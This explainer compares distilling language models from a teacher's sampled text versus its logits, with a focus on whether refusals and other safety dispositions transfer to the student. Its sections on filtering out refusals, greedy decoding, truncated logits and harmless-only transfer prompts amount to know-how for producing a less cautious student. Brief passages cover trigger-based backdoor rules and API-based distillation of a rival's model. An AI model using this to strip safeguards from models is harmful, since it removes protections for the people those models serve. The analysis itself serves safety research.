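# Which safety dispositions transfer when a model is distilled from sampled text or from logits

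## Two ways to train one model on another

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to get most of the performance of a large, slow model from a small one that was cheaper to run. With language models, a company can also send prompts to a competitor's model through an API, the interface that lets outside software query it, and train its own model on the replies. Either way, the developer usually wants the teacher's abilities, such as coding or translation. The teacher also has safety behaviors that its own developer trained into it, such as refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent, and these may or may not transfer to the student.

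A student model can learn from text the teacher writes or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities are usually harder to get, but they contain more information about what else the teacher might have written.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

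$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a lower one concentrates them on the most likely token. The software running the model samples one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 200-token reply takes 200 rounds.

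A reply shows only the tokens the model sampled. In an example from OpenAI's tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023), GPT-4o mini is asked to classify a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra as technology, politics, sports or art. Its top answer is "Art", with a probability of 97.23 percent, and its second is "Sports", with 1.39 percent, but the one-word reply shows only "Art".

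During its first training, a model learns to give high probability to the token that came next in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, including one that refuses some requests. Changing every weight (the numbers that make up the model) takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains two thin matrices alongside each large one. A layer that computed $Wx$ then computes $Wx + BAx$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, then $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the technique, reported that it could reduce the number of trainable parameters for GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. $B$ usually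 starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so the student begins training with exactly the behaviour it had before, which is one reason to examine that behaviour before distillation.

### Where the two methods came from

Logit distillation is the older method. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already trained small models to match the logits of large ones when Hinton, Vinyals and Dean generalised the idea and named it distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked with image and speech classifiers, and argued that a model's probabilities for the wrong answers hold much of what it has learned. For example, a good image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will still rate that mistake as many times more likely than mistaking the BMW for a carrot. Because the label "BMW" contains none of this information, they trained the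 student on the teacher's full set of probabilities. They also raised the temperature in both models so that the very small probabilities would affect the student's training.

On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when it was trained on the correct labels alone. It made 74 when it was also trained to match the probabilities of a larger network, which made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set, the examples on which the student learns from the teacher. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of its errors occurred because training had left its bias towards the answer "3" too low. When they raised this bias to the value that worked best on the test set, the student got 98.6 percent of the threes right. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

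That result matters for safety because it means a teacher's probabilities can transmit information about cases that are absent from the training examples. But a ten-way digit classifier is very different from a chatbot, and only experiments on language models can show whether refusals transfer in the same way.

Text distillation comes from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tried two ways of shrinking a translation model. In one, they applied the 2015 method at every word of a sentence. In the other, they trained a large teacher, had it translate all the source sentences in the training data, and trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. The teacher translated using beam search, which builds several candidate sentences in parallel and returns the highest-scoring one. Kim and Rush mentioned random sampling only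 as an alternative. Developers who distil from chatbots today mostly use sampled replies, but they still train the student on text the teacher wrote.

Training on a teacher's text can work better than training on its probabilities. Kim and Rush scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Their 84-million-parameter English-to-German student scored 14.7 after learning from human translations, 15.4 when it also learned the teacher's probabilities for each word in those translations, and 18.9 after training on the teacher's own translations without any probabilities.

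The students in this comparison learned from different sentences as well as different kinds of signal. Kim and Rush also ran a cleaner comparison, in which they added the teacher's probabilities to a student's training on the teacher's translations. The German student did no better, at 18.7, while a much smaller Thai-to-English student rose from 12.8 to 13.7. Comparisons of the two methods on safety have the same problem, and the most informative ones hold everything else fixed.

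### One refusal, by both routes

Suppose a developer sends the teacher a request for help breaking into a neighbour's car, and the teacher answers "I cannot help with that." If each word and the full stop count as one token, the answer has six tokens. The table shows what the student receives for the first three, using invented probabilities.

| Text so far | Text distillation | Logit distillation |
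|---|---|---|
| The request | "I" | "I" 88%, "Sorry" 7%, "First" 3%, all others 2% |
| The request, then "I" | "cannot" | "cannot" 70%, "am" 15%, "can" 9%, all others 6% |
| The request, then "I cannot" | "help" | "help" 80%, "provide" 14%, "advise" 4%, all others 2% |

In text distillation, the developer saves the six tokens and fine-tunes the student on them. Training raises the student's probability of "I" after the request, then of "cannot" after "I", and so on to the full stop. The saved tokens would be the same whether the teacher refused this request every time or only four times in five.

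In logit distillation, the student receives the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each of the six positions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that makes 600,000 numbers for one short sentence. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, with the gap usually measured by KL divergence. The data include other ways the teacher might have begun a refusal. They also include its slight tendency to comply with the request, since "First" could begin a set of instructions and "I can" could begin an offer of help.

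In both methods, the developer gives the teacher a set of transfer prompts, and these determine which of the teacher's habits can appear in the training data. If the prompts were all algebra problems, the data would contain few or no refusals.

The names for the two methods vary between papers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls distillation "black-box" when only the teacher's text is available and "white-box" when the student can use the teacher's probabilities or inner layers. *Survey on Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. But *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (El Haddad and Colombo, 2024) uses "black box" for methods that need only the logits. The terms "text distillation" and "logit distillation" avoid this ambiguity.

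### Access is one thing, method another

A developer's access to a teacher does not determine what the developer trains on. A rival company has the least access, though it can sometimes get more than text. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option that, on models that support it, returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position with their log probabilities. In the car example, those 20 would include "First". A rival with that option could do a truncated form of logit distillation on the teacher's own replies.

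Some of the strongest models no longer provide log probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop requests for them unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting, so their customers get only text. Smaller models in the family, such as GPT-6 Luna, still have it. Anthropic's compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's interface ignores requests for log probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. The layer also withholds the reasoning that Claude writes before its answer, though Anthropic's own interface can supply a summary of it.

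Google's position is less clear. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. A user later posted *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* on Google's developer forum after getting an error message that the models did not support them. Another user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that they were missing from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash but worked on the older 2.5 Flash. These customer reports do not establish whether Google meant the change to last.

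When only the teacher's text is available, the common approach is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's replies. Chi and colleagues instead had the student write its own replies. They trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell these from the replies of the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, and rewarded the student for replies that the discriminator scored highly. GPT-4o then graded the results for general quality. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text and 52.1 after this procedure, compared with 51.7 for the teacher. Training on the student's own replies is more common when the teacher can score every token of them, a method called on-policy distillation.

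A teacher's owner can compute its text, logits and the activity of its inner layers, and so can anyone who downloads a model with published weights. Some owners train students on more than text. Google, for example, trains its small Gemma models on a larger model's probabilities. Others use only text, often because the teacher and student have different tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. If the teacher's tokenizer treats "cannot" as one token and the student's splits it into "can" and "not", the two lists of probabilities do not line up and the KL divergence has no meaning. El Haddad and Colombo found that the tokenizer of BLOOMZ, an open model, contained only 30 percent of the vocabulary of Mistral, another open model.

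Their workaround sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and compares them rank by rank, alongside ordinary training on the teacher's text. In the car example, this would push the student to put about 88 percent on its first choice and 3 percent on its third, but the student would not learn from the comparison that the third choice should be "First". It could learn how firmly the teacher refuses without learning what the teacher would have written otherwise.

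Storage is another reason to use sampled text. At two bytes per number, full probabilities over a vocabulary of 100,000 take up 200 terabytes for a billion tokens, while the text itself takes up a few gigabytes. A developer can also read the text, filter it and reuse it with any student.

### Dispositions

A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model behaves, as distinct from what it is able to do. Two models may both know how to make a poison while only one of them will explain it. Distillation could copy the knowledge and lose the reluctance, or the other way round. The dispositions that bear on safety include these:

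- Refusing harmful requests. The usual measure is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers. A model can score well on it by refusing nearly everything, so careful studies also look for over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests.
- Following a rule that applies only under some condition, for instance refusing a subject only when a certain phrase is in the prompt. When someone trains in such a behaviour and ties it to a particular trigger, it is a backdoor.
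- Admitting ignorance instead of making up an answer.
- Habits to do with bias and privacy, such as avoiding stereotypes or declining to give out a private person's address.
- Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that dress up a forbidden request, perhaps as fiction or role-play, to get past a refusal.
- Tone, including how warmly, cautiously or apologetically a model writes.

Neither method copies protections outside the model's weights into a student. For example, a company may run classifiers over prompts and replies, check who its customers are and monitor accounts. However, a classifier that blocks a rival's prompt does change what training data the rival can collect.

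Tone is present in almost every reply, so nearly any collection of text will contain it. A million ordinary replies may include no example of a conditional rule, and resistance to jailbreaks appears only when somebody attempts one. All six dispositions are therefore unlikely to transfer equally well, and training on text is unlikely to transfer the same ones as training on probabilities.

Testing only the finished student cannot show which safety dispositions transferred from the teacher. A student that refuses a dangerous request may have learned to do so from the teacher, but it may also have refused before distillation or learned to in later safety training. A student that complies may do so because none of the transfer prompts led the teacher to refuse.

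## What sampled text leaves out of the teacher's probabilities

One sampled reply contains far less information than the teacher's full probabilities. Yet training on sampled text pushes the student in the same direction on average as training on the probabilities, though with more noise, if both use the same prompts and the text is an ordinary sample at temperature 1. The noise matters little except for things the teacher does rarely, where it matters a great deal. Several common ways of preparing the training data also make the average direction differ.

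### The two losses

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which both methods compute at every position of a reply. Call the prompt plus the reply so far the prefix, $s$, and write $p_T(v \mid s)$ and $p_S(v \mid s)$ for the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$ after that prefix. In text distillation, the teacher samples one token $a$, and the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{text}} = -\log p_S(a \mid s)$$

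This is zero if the student was already certain of $a$, and it grows as the student's probability for $a$ falls. Logit distillation usually takes the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary:

$$\ell_{\text{logit}} = \sum_v p_T(v \mid s)\,\log \frac{p_T(v \mid s)}{p_S(v \mid s)}$$

This is zero only when the two models agree on every token.

The teacher samples token $v$ with probability $p_T(v \mid s)$, so over many samples the text loss averages out to

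$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{text}}] = -\sum_v p_T(v \mid s)\,\log p_S(v \mid s) = \ell_{\text{logit}} + H(p_T)$$

The last term is the teacher's entropy, which measures how evenly the teacher spreads its probabilities. It does not depend on the student, so training the student cannot change it. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) state this equivalence in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, but warn that with finite data and a student of limited size, the two losses can still produce different students.

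Training raises a token's logit when the gradient on it is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive. In logit distillation, this gradient is the student's probability for the token minus the teacher's. In text distillation, it is the student's probability minus 1 for the token the teacher sampled, and the student's probability for every other token. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The gradients in logit distillation are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the teacher samples the first token, the gradients in text distillation are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

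| Training signal | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, when the teacher samples A (70%) | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Text, when the teacher samples B (20%) | +0.5 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Text, when the teacher samples C (10%) | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| Text, weighted average | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Logits | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The last two rows are identical, but no single sample gives the student that signal. The variance of the text gradient, added up over the three tokens, is

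$$\sum_v p_T(v)\,(1 - p_T(v)) = 1 - \sum_v p_T(v)^2 = 1 - (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46$$

The typical error is the square root of that variance, about 0.68, while the true gradient has a length of only about 0.24, so one sampled token gives mostly noise. Averaging 100 independent samples from the same position reduces the variance to 0.0046 and the typical error to 0.07. When one token has nearly all of the teacher's probability, sampling adds little noise. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the variance from one sample is 0.02.

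Hinton and colleagues had already given lower variance as a reason to train on probabilities. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) worked out the consequences for classifiers in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*. They proved that sampled labels and exact probabilities lead to the same best student, provided the student is flexible enough to represent those probabilities. At that best student, the gradient on every example is zero with exact probabilities but not with sampled labels, so training on sampled labels keeps jittering around it. Their theorem concerns the true probability of each class, which a teacher can only estimate. A developer who wants to copy the teacher doesn't need to estimate anything, because the teacher's own probabilities are the target.

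The same reasoning applies to whole replies. Kim and Rush wrote the ideal loss for text distillation as an average over every reply the teacher might give, and the loss on one sampled reply is an unbiased estimate of that average. If a developer scores that reply with the teacher's logits, the choice of next token no longer adds noise at any position, but the prefixes are still a random sample. Removing part of the noise does not always help. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) tried a similar refinement with text written by the student and found no measurable gain that would justify the added complexity.

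### A refusal at 40 percent and a refusal at one in 1,000

Suppose the teacher has a 0.4 probability of refusing a borderline prompt, such as a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Suppose also that the first token determines whether it refuses, so "I" begins a refusal and "Mixing" begins an answer.

If the developer decodes greedily, always taking the most likely token, the text begins with "Mixing" every time and contains no sign that the teacher ever refuses. If the developer samples one reply, the student sees either a refusal or an answer, and the training target for this prompt puts all the probability on whichever was sampled. Training on the logits instead gives the student the 0.4 directly.

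Sampling conveys the teacher's refusal rate better over many prompts. Across 100 prompts of this kind, the text would contain about 40 refusals, usually between 30 and 50, and a student that treats the prompts alike would learn roughly the right rate. Sampling ten responses to the single prompt would also help, since the chance that none is a refusal is only 0.6 percent. Text from greedy decoding would contain no refusals in either case.

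The logits also leave out part of this refusal. If the sampled reply begins with "Mixing", the logits at every later position give the teacher's probabilities for continuing that answer. The student learns to begin a refusal 40 percent of the time, but it must learn the rest of the refusal from other prompts or already know it.

If a refusal token has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on each of 3,000 prompts, a sampled dataset will contain three refusals on average, and the chance that it contains none is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5 percent. At 1 in 100,000, the expected number is 0.03, and about 97 percent of sampled datasets contain no refusals. The rest overstate the teacher's refusal rate, because even one refusal in 3,000 replies is 33 times that rate. These errors average out over all possible datasets, but a developer trains on only one.

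The teacher's logits include the small probability of the refusal token at every one of the 3,000 prompts, but the student may still not learn it. If the student starts with almost no probability on that token, the gradient on the token's logit is about 0.001 at each prompt, and other differences between the models can easily outweigh it. If the teacher's probability is 1 in 100,000, the gradient is a hundred times smaller.

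In *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) found that only 0.0023 percent of all token probabilities were above 0.01 in 16 sequences scored by GPT-2. They also showed that two different sets of logits, (−1, −4, 4) and (1, −9, 6), give nearly the same probabilities. The middle token has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 in the first set and about 1 in 3 million in the second. A rare refusal that began with that token would be about 1,000 times more likely in the first case, but the KL loss between the two is small. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed a loss that compares differences between logits directly. Most of what researchers call logit distillation still compares probabilities, so it uses less of the teacher's output than the name suggests.

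### What breaks the equivalence

Greedy decoding rounds the teacher's tendencies to 0 or 100 percent, so a teacher that refuses a prompt 40 percent of the time appears never to refuse it. Sampling at a low temperature distorts the rate less. At a temperature of 0.5, 40 percent becomes 31 percent. Drawing more samples reduces noise but does not correct either error, because the samples still come from the distorted distribution.

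Developers still decode greedily when they want one best answer. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) at NVIDIA did so in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, where they had a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters reason about financial headlines and sort them into 35 classes. Kim and Rush used beam search, which also looks for a single best output. With their narrowest search, which amounts to greedy decoding, the chosen translation had on average 1.3 percent of the teacher's total probability in their German experiments and 2.3 percent in their Thai ones. The students still translated well because translation requires only one good output, but copying a teacher's caution also requires information about how often the teacher would have done something else.

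Before training the student, many developers discard replies that look unhelpful or wrong. If a developer deletes every refusal from the borderline example, the student trains only on answers, as if the teacher never refused. Deleting the unsafe answers instead can make the student more cautious than the teacher.

Filtering out refusals removes less from logits than from sampled text. If the developer deletes the refusals but scores the remaining answers with the teacher's logits, the refusal token still has a probability of 0.4 at the first position of each answer. The refusals disappear from the logits only if the developer also drops the prompts.

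A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and its owner may withhold that thinking from customers. The visible answers are still a fair sample of how the teacher answers, so if the teacher refuses 40 percent of the time, a student can learn that rate from them, but not how the teacher decided whether to refuse.

Logits can be less informative when the teacher reasons before answering. If the teacher settles the question while thinking, the refusal token has a probability near 0 or 1 by the time the answer starts. The 0.4 probability of refusal is spread over the earlier reasoning tokens. Ghita and colleagues note that when their teacher reasons first, its probabilities for the final label depend on that reasoning. A developer could score the answer without the reasoning in the prefix, but this would measure how the teacher behaves when it does not think first.

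When distilling from logits, Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of both teacher and student to give unlikely tokens more weight. If only two tokens are possible, a temperature of 2 turns a probability of 1 in 1,000 into about 3 percent. Text sampled at temperature 1 doesn't give unlikely tokens this extra weight, so training on it produces different expected gradients. A student that matches the teacher perfectly at temperature 2 also matches it at temperature 1, but a student too small to match everything will use more of its capacity on unlikely tokens when trained at the higher temperature. This doesn't always help. When Hinton and colleagues shrank their digit classifier to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher or lower ones.

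*Let the Data Decide* (Yuan, Li and Xu, 2026) reports that developers who distil during pre-training typically apply the temperature when they prepare the teacher's stored probabilities. If the student's own temperature stays at 1, only the teacher's probabilities are softened, and the student learns the softened values rather than the original ones. In the two-token case, a refusal that the teacher gives once in 1,000 replies is one the student would give about once in 33.

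**The direction of the KL divergence.** The loss above weights each token by the teacher's probability. Some developers instead use the reverse KL divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives the gradients for both versions. Suppose the teacher gives a refusal token a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the student gives it 1 in a million. By those formulas, the gradient raising the token's logit is about 140 times smaller with the reverse version, so a student that almost never refuses gets very little correction.

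Text distillation trains the student on replies that the teacher wrote. In logit distillation, the teacher can score any text, including answers written by people or, in on-policy distillation, by the student. For example, the text might be a dangerous request followed by a 300-token answer from a person who complied. At the first token of the answer, the teacher's probabilities favour a refusal. From the second token on, the prefix contains the start of a compliant answer, and the student learns how the teacher would continue it. The teacher may break off and refuse, or it may continue the answer. If it continues, the student is trained to refuse at one position and to comply at the other 299.

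In use, the student also has to continue its own text, and its mistakes can lead to prefixes that the teacher would never have produced. Wang and colleagues call the extra error this causes exposure bias. Across seven main teacher-student pairs, they found that training on a mixture of the two losses gave better results on commonsense, mathematics and coding tests than logit distillation alone. Students trained on the mixture matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's own text, but lost less accuracy when continuing their own. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sampled tokens concentrating the student's probability on a few safe choices, which helps wherever one wrong token ruins what follows. The first token of a reply to a dangerous request seems to be such a place, though they did not test refusals.

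### Why stored logits are seldom complete

Few developers keep the teacher's full probabilities because they take up so much space. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing them for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Meta's open Llama 3 models. Developers therefore store a small part of each distribution, and which part they store can matter as much as whether they use text or logits.

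The simplest approach, top-k, keeps the $k$ largest probabilities, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains to sum to 1. With the three tokens from the table and $k = 2$, the student learns 0.78, 0.22 and 0 where the teacher had 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The student becomes too confident in the likely tokens, and training pushes the missing token's probability towards zero, which for a rare refusal is worse than giving the student no information about that token.

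Keeping the teacher's top 1,000 token probabilities always includes a refusal token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more, because at most 1,000 tokens can be that likely. A refusal token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may be lost. Some of OpenAI's models return 20 log probabilities, in which case only a token above about 5 percent is certain to be included.

Anshumann and colleagues measured the damage by training 300-million-parameter models on web text with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. A lower loss means better next-token predictions, and calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy.

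| Training signal | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The web text alone, without a teacher | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 12 teacher probabilities | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 300 teacher probabilities | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| About 12 randomly sampled tokens | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| All teacher probabilities | 2.75 | 0.7% |

The students that learned from the top 12 probabilities did worse than students with no teacher. Random sampling matched the full probabilities while using the same amount of storage as the top 12. The developer draws tokens from the teacher's distribution, 50 times at each position in Anshumann and colleagues' set-up, and stores how often each one came up. These frequencies match the teacher's probabilities on average, and Anshumann and colleagues prove that any sampling scheme with that property preserves the expected gradient. *Distillation with Errors* (2026) contains a similar proof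 for another sparse method. Anshumann and colleagues also measured the angle between each method's gradient and the full-probability gradient, which was 4 degrees for random sampling and 58 degrees for the top 12.

Text distillation draws one token from the teacher's probabilities at each position. Drawing fifty at each of the 3,000 prompts instead would produce the 1-in-1,000 refusal token about 150 times. If the token's probability were 1 in 100,000, the chance of never drawing it would fall from 97 percent with one draw per prompt to 22 percent with fifty. Gemma 3's developers used a related scheme with 256 sampled logits per token.

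Another fix is to keep the top-k tokens and add one extra entry for all the remaining probability. This stops the student from becoming overconfident in the top tokens, but it doesn't record how the teacher divides the remainder among the other tokens. A refusal token outside the top k therefore keeps whatever share of the remainder the student already gave it.

Stored probabilities can also be wrong if the teacher computed them after different preceding text from what the student sees. This happened when Anshumann and colleagues at first shuffled their documents differently for the two models. Their students got 79 to 90 percent of the benefit of running the teacher live, compared with 96 percent once the preceding text matched.

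### Different tokenizers

The KL formula divides the teacher's probability for a token by the student's probability for the same token. If the student's vocabulary lacks the token, there is nothing to divide by. The two models' token positions also stop matching, as in the earlier "cannot" example. Text distillation avoids both problems because the developer can retokenize the finished text with the student's tokenizer.

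When the vocabularies differ only slightly, a developer can ignore the tokens they do not share. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, did this for a Gemma 3 teacher whose vocabulary was a little larger than its student's. For larger differences, the developer can compare the two models' sorted probabilities, as in *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, but sorting discards which token each probability belongs to. If the teacher answers a prompt with probability 0.6 and refuses with probability 0.4, a student that refuses with probability 0.6 and answers with probability 0.4 incurs no loss from this comparison. The student can learn which response should be more likely only from the ordinary training on text that accompanies the comparison.

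### Prompts that nobody asked

The sampled-text and logit losses are both averages over the transfer prompts, so neither includes a term for any other prompt. If the transfer prompts are all algebra problems, the logits may include a tiny probability that the teacher refuses one, but they don't show how it responds to a request for a nerve agent. The student's response to that request depends on how it generalises and on how it behaved before distillation.

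Probabilities can sometimes make up for missing examples, as when Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise a 3 without seeing one. But when the transfer set in the same paper contained only 7s and 8s, the student misclassified 47.3 percent of the test digits. Correcting its bias towards those two answers reduced this to 13.2 percent, still far above the 0.7 percent for a student that had learned from all ten digits. The digits were also a favourable case, since a badly written 8 resembles a 3 much more than an algebra problem resembles a request for a weapon.

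A broad change to a teacher can leave traces in its output on unrelated prompts. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found that some students picked up a teacher's knowledge of a test solely from number sequences the teacher had written. A rule that applies only to certain requests is less likely to leave such traces.

Prompt coverage therefore affects the student separately from the choice of method, and outside controlled experiments the two effects are easily confused. A rival that pays for API access and trains on sampled text may ask mostly about code, while the teacher's owner may train on logits from billions of tokens of general text. If the two students refuse at different rates, the prompts could explain the whole difference.

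### What the experiments should find

If this account is right, the following should hold:

- For behaviour that appears often in the training replies, such as tone or the refusal of plainly harmful requests, the two methods should give similar results on the same prompts. The gap should shrink as the developer adds data.
- For behaviour that is rare or absent in the sampled text, logits should transfer more, provided that truncation has not removed it. Mansurov and colleagues tested this with a hidden refusal rule whose full trigger the students never saw in training, and it passed through logits but hardly at all through text.
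- Putting the relevant prompts into the transfer set should remove much of that advantage. Sumit and colleagues placed the trigger in 150 of 3,000 prompts, and in one of their model families text alone then carried most of the rule.
- Deleting refusals from the teacher's text should make the student refuse less, however cautious the teacher is.
- When the transfer prompts are all harmless, neither method should reliably pass on refusals of harmful requests, and the student's starting weights should matter more than the teacher.

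## Gemma and other small models distilled by their own developers

Google's Gemma models are among the best-documented small models trained on a larger model's probabilities. Anyone can download their weights, and Google designs them to run on phones, laptops and single high-end graphics cards. Unlike a rival using an API, Gemma's developers have the teacher's full probabilities and a tokenizer that teacher and student can share. Gemma is therefore a natural place to check whether safety dispositions transfer easily through logits.

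Google trained the Gemma models on text from larger models, filtered that text for unsafe content and gave the models separate safety training. The models do well on Google's own safety tests, but Google has not published an experiment that separates the effects of these steps on safety.

### Gemma 2: teacher probabilities in place of the next token

A language model is first pre-trained on trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other documents. In post-training, it then learns to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. A developer can distil at either stage or both.

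*Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes three models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. During pre-training, the two smaller models learned from a larger model's probabilities for the next token of each document, instead of from the actual next token. The largest model learned without a teacher at this stage, from 13 trillion tokens of text. The team used distillation because small models were improving only slowly with more text, and it wanted them to learn more from each token.

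The team tested this step separately. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when it learned from the text alone, and 67.7 when it learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. A second test measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Training with a teacher lowered perplexity from 23 to 21 for a 200-million-parameter student and from 17 to 15 for a 1-billion-parameter student. Both tests measured ability, and the team did not report refusal rates for these models.

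Post-training combined distillation from text and from logits. For the text distillation, the team fine-tuned the models on real and machine-written prompts, with answers written mostly by a larger teacher. Some of the prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, from which the team used only the questions. The team used logits in on-policy distillation on the students' own replies.

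The team then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is trained to get high scores from the reward model. Gemma 2's reward model was about ten times the size of the chatbot. Finally, the team averaged the weights of models from different training runs. A refusal in the finished model could have come from any of these steps.

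### Gemma 3: 256 sampled tokens and an instruction-tuned teacher

The Gemma Team used distillation for every size of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. According to its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the team sampled 256 of the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary at each position of the pre-training text, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It kept the teacher's probabilities for those tokens, set all the others to zero and rescaled the result to sum to 1.

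This differs slightly from the random sampling that Anshumann and colleagues tested, which set each token's target to how often it was drawn. Suppose the 256 draws are independent and the sampled tokens hold nearly all of the probability. A token that the teacher gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 will then be sampled at about 23 percent of positions, where its target will be roughly the teacher's probability. Its target will be zero at the other positions, so on average the student learns a little under a quarter of the teacher's rate. For a token with a probability of 40 percent, the distortion is negligible. Gemma 3's pre-training targets may therefore understate the teacher's rarest tendencies, though they contain far more information than a single sampled token would.

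In post-training, the team used what it called an improved version of distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher. It cited the 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues and later work on on-policy distillation, but did not specify the loss, name the teacher or publish the transfer prompts. Gemma 3 has the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0, so a Gemini model could have scored its text without a vocabulary mismatch.

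Google then used reinforcement learning with rewards for helpfulness, mathematics, coding and following instructions. This training also aimed to minimise harmful output. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3* attributes the results to a combination of distillation, reinforcement learning and model merging.

The Gemma 3 team also used logit distillation to make compressed versions of the models, which store each weight with fewer bits. They trained each compressed version for about 5,000 steps to match the probabilities of the uncompressed model. The teacher is the finished, safety-trained chatbot, and the student starts as a less precise copy of the same weights. The student should keep most of its refusals, mainly because it had them before distillation began.

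### Why the stage matters

In pre-training distillation, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in a document. If the document is a web page that explains why nobody should mix bleach with ammonia, it contains no request for the teacher to refuse, and the teacher's probabilities describe how such a page is likely to continue.

If the teacher has only been pre-trained, it also has little tendency to refuse that a student could learn. Its training data includes refusals from the web, such as forum posts where somebody declines to help, and it can predict them about as often as they occur there. But it has had little or no training to prefer refusing over answering, so its student may learn what a refusal looks like without acquiring a tendency to refuse.

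An instruction-tuned teacher has learned to refuse certain requests, usually within a chat format. Gemma's chat models use special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. When a dangerous request comes before those tokens, the teacher may put 99 percent of its probability on the start of a refusal. A student that learns from the teacher's output at that position is trained directly to refuse.

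Developers can also use an instruction-tuned teacher during pre-training, which makes the division less clear. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and two universities, describes this as increasingly common and cites Gemma 3 and a recent Meta system as examples. The Gemma 3 report specifies an instruction-tuned teacher only for post-training, so it is uncertain whether the pre-training teacher was also instruction-tuned. Even if that teacher had safety training, ordinary documents rarely contain the chat markers and requests that would lead it to refuse.

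He and colleagues also tested whether the effect of the same kind of distillation depends on the stage of training. Their students had a billion parameters, and their teachers were instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2, a model whose developers have published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. Some students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. Others had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained on another 60 billion, a stage known as mid-training. Both groups used the same data mixture.

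Compared with ordinary training, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall of facts in students that started from random weights. In students that had already been trained, it improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts. He and colleagues found that these students had already learned 67 percent of the facts about which the teacher was most confident, but only 5 percent of those about which it was least confident. The teacher's probabilities were therefore least useful for the facts the students still had to learn.

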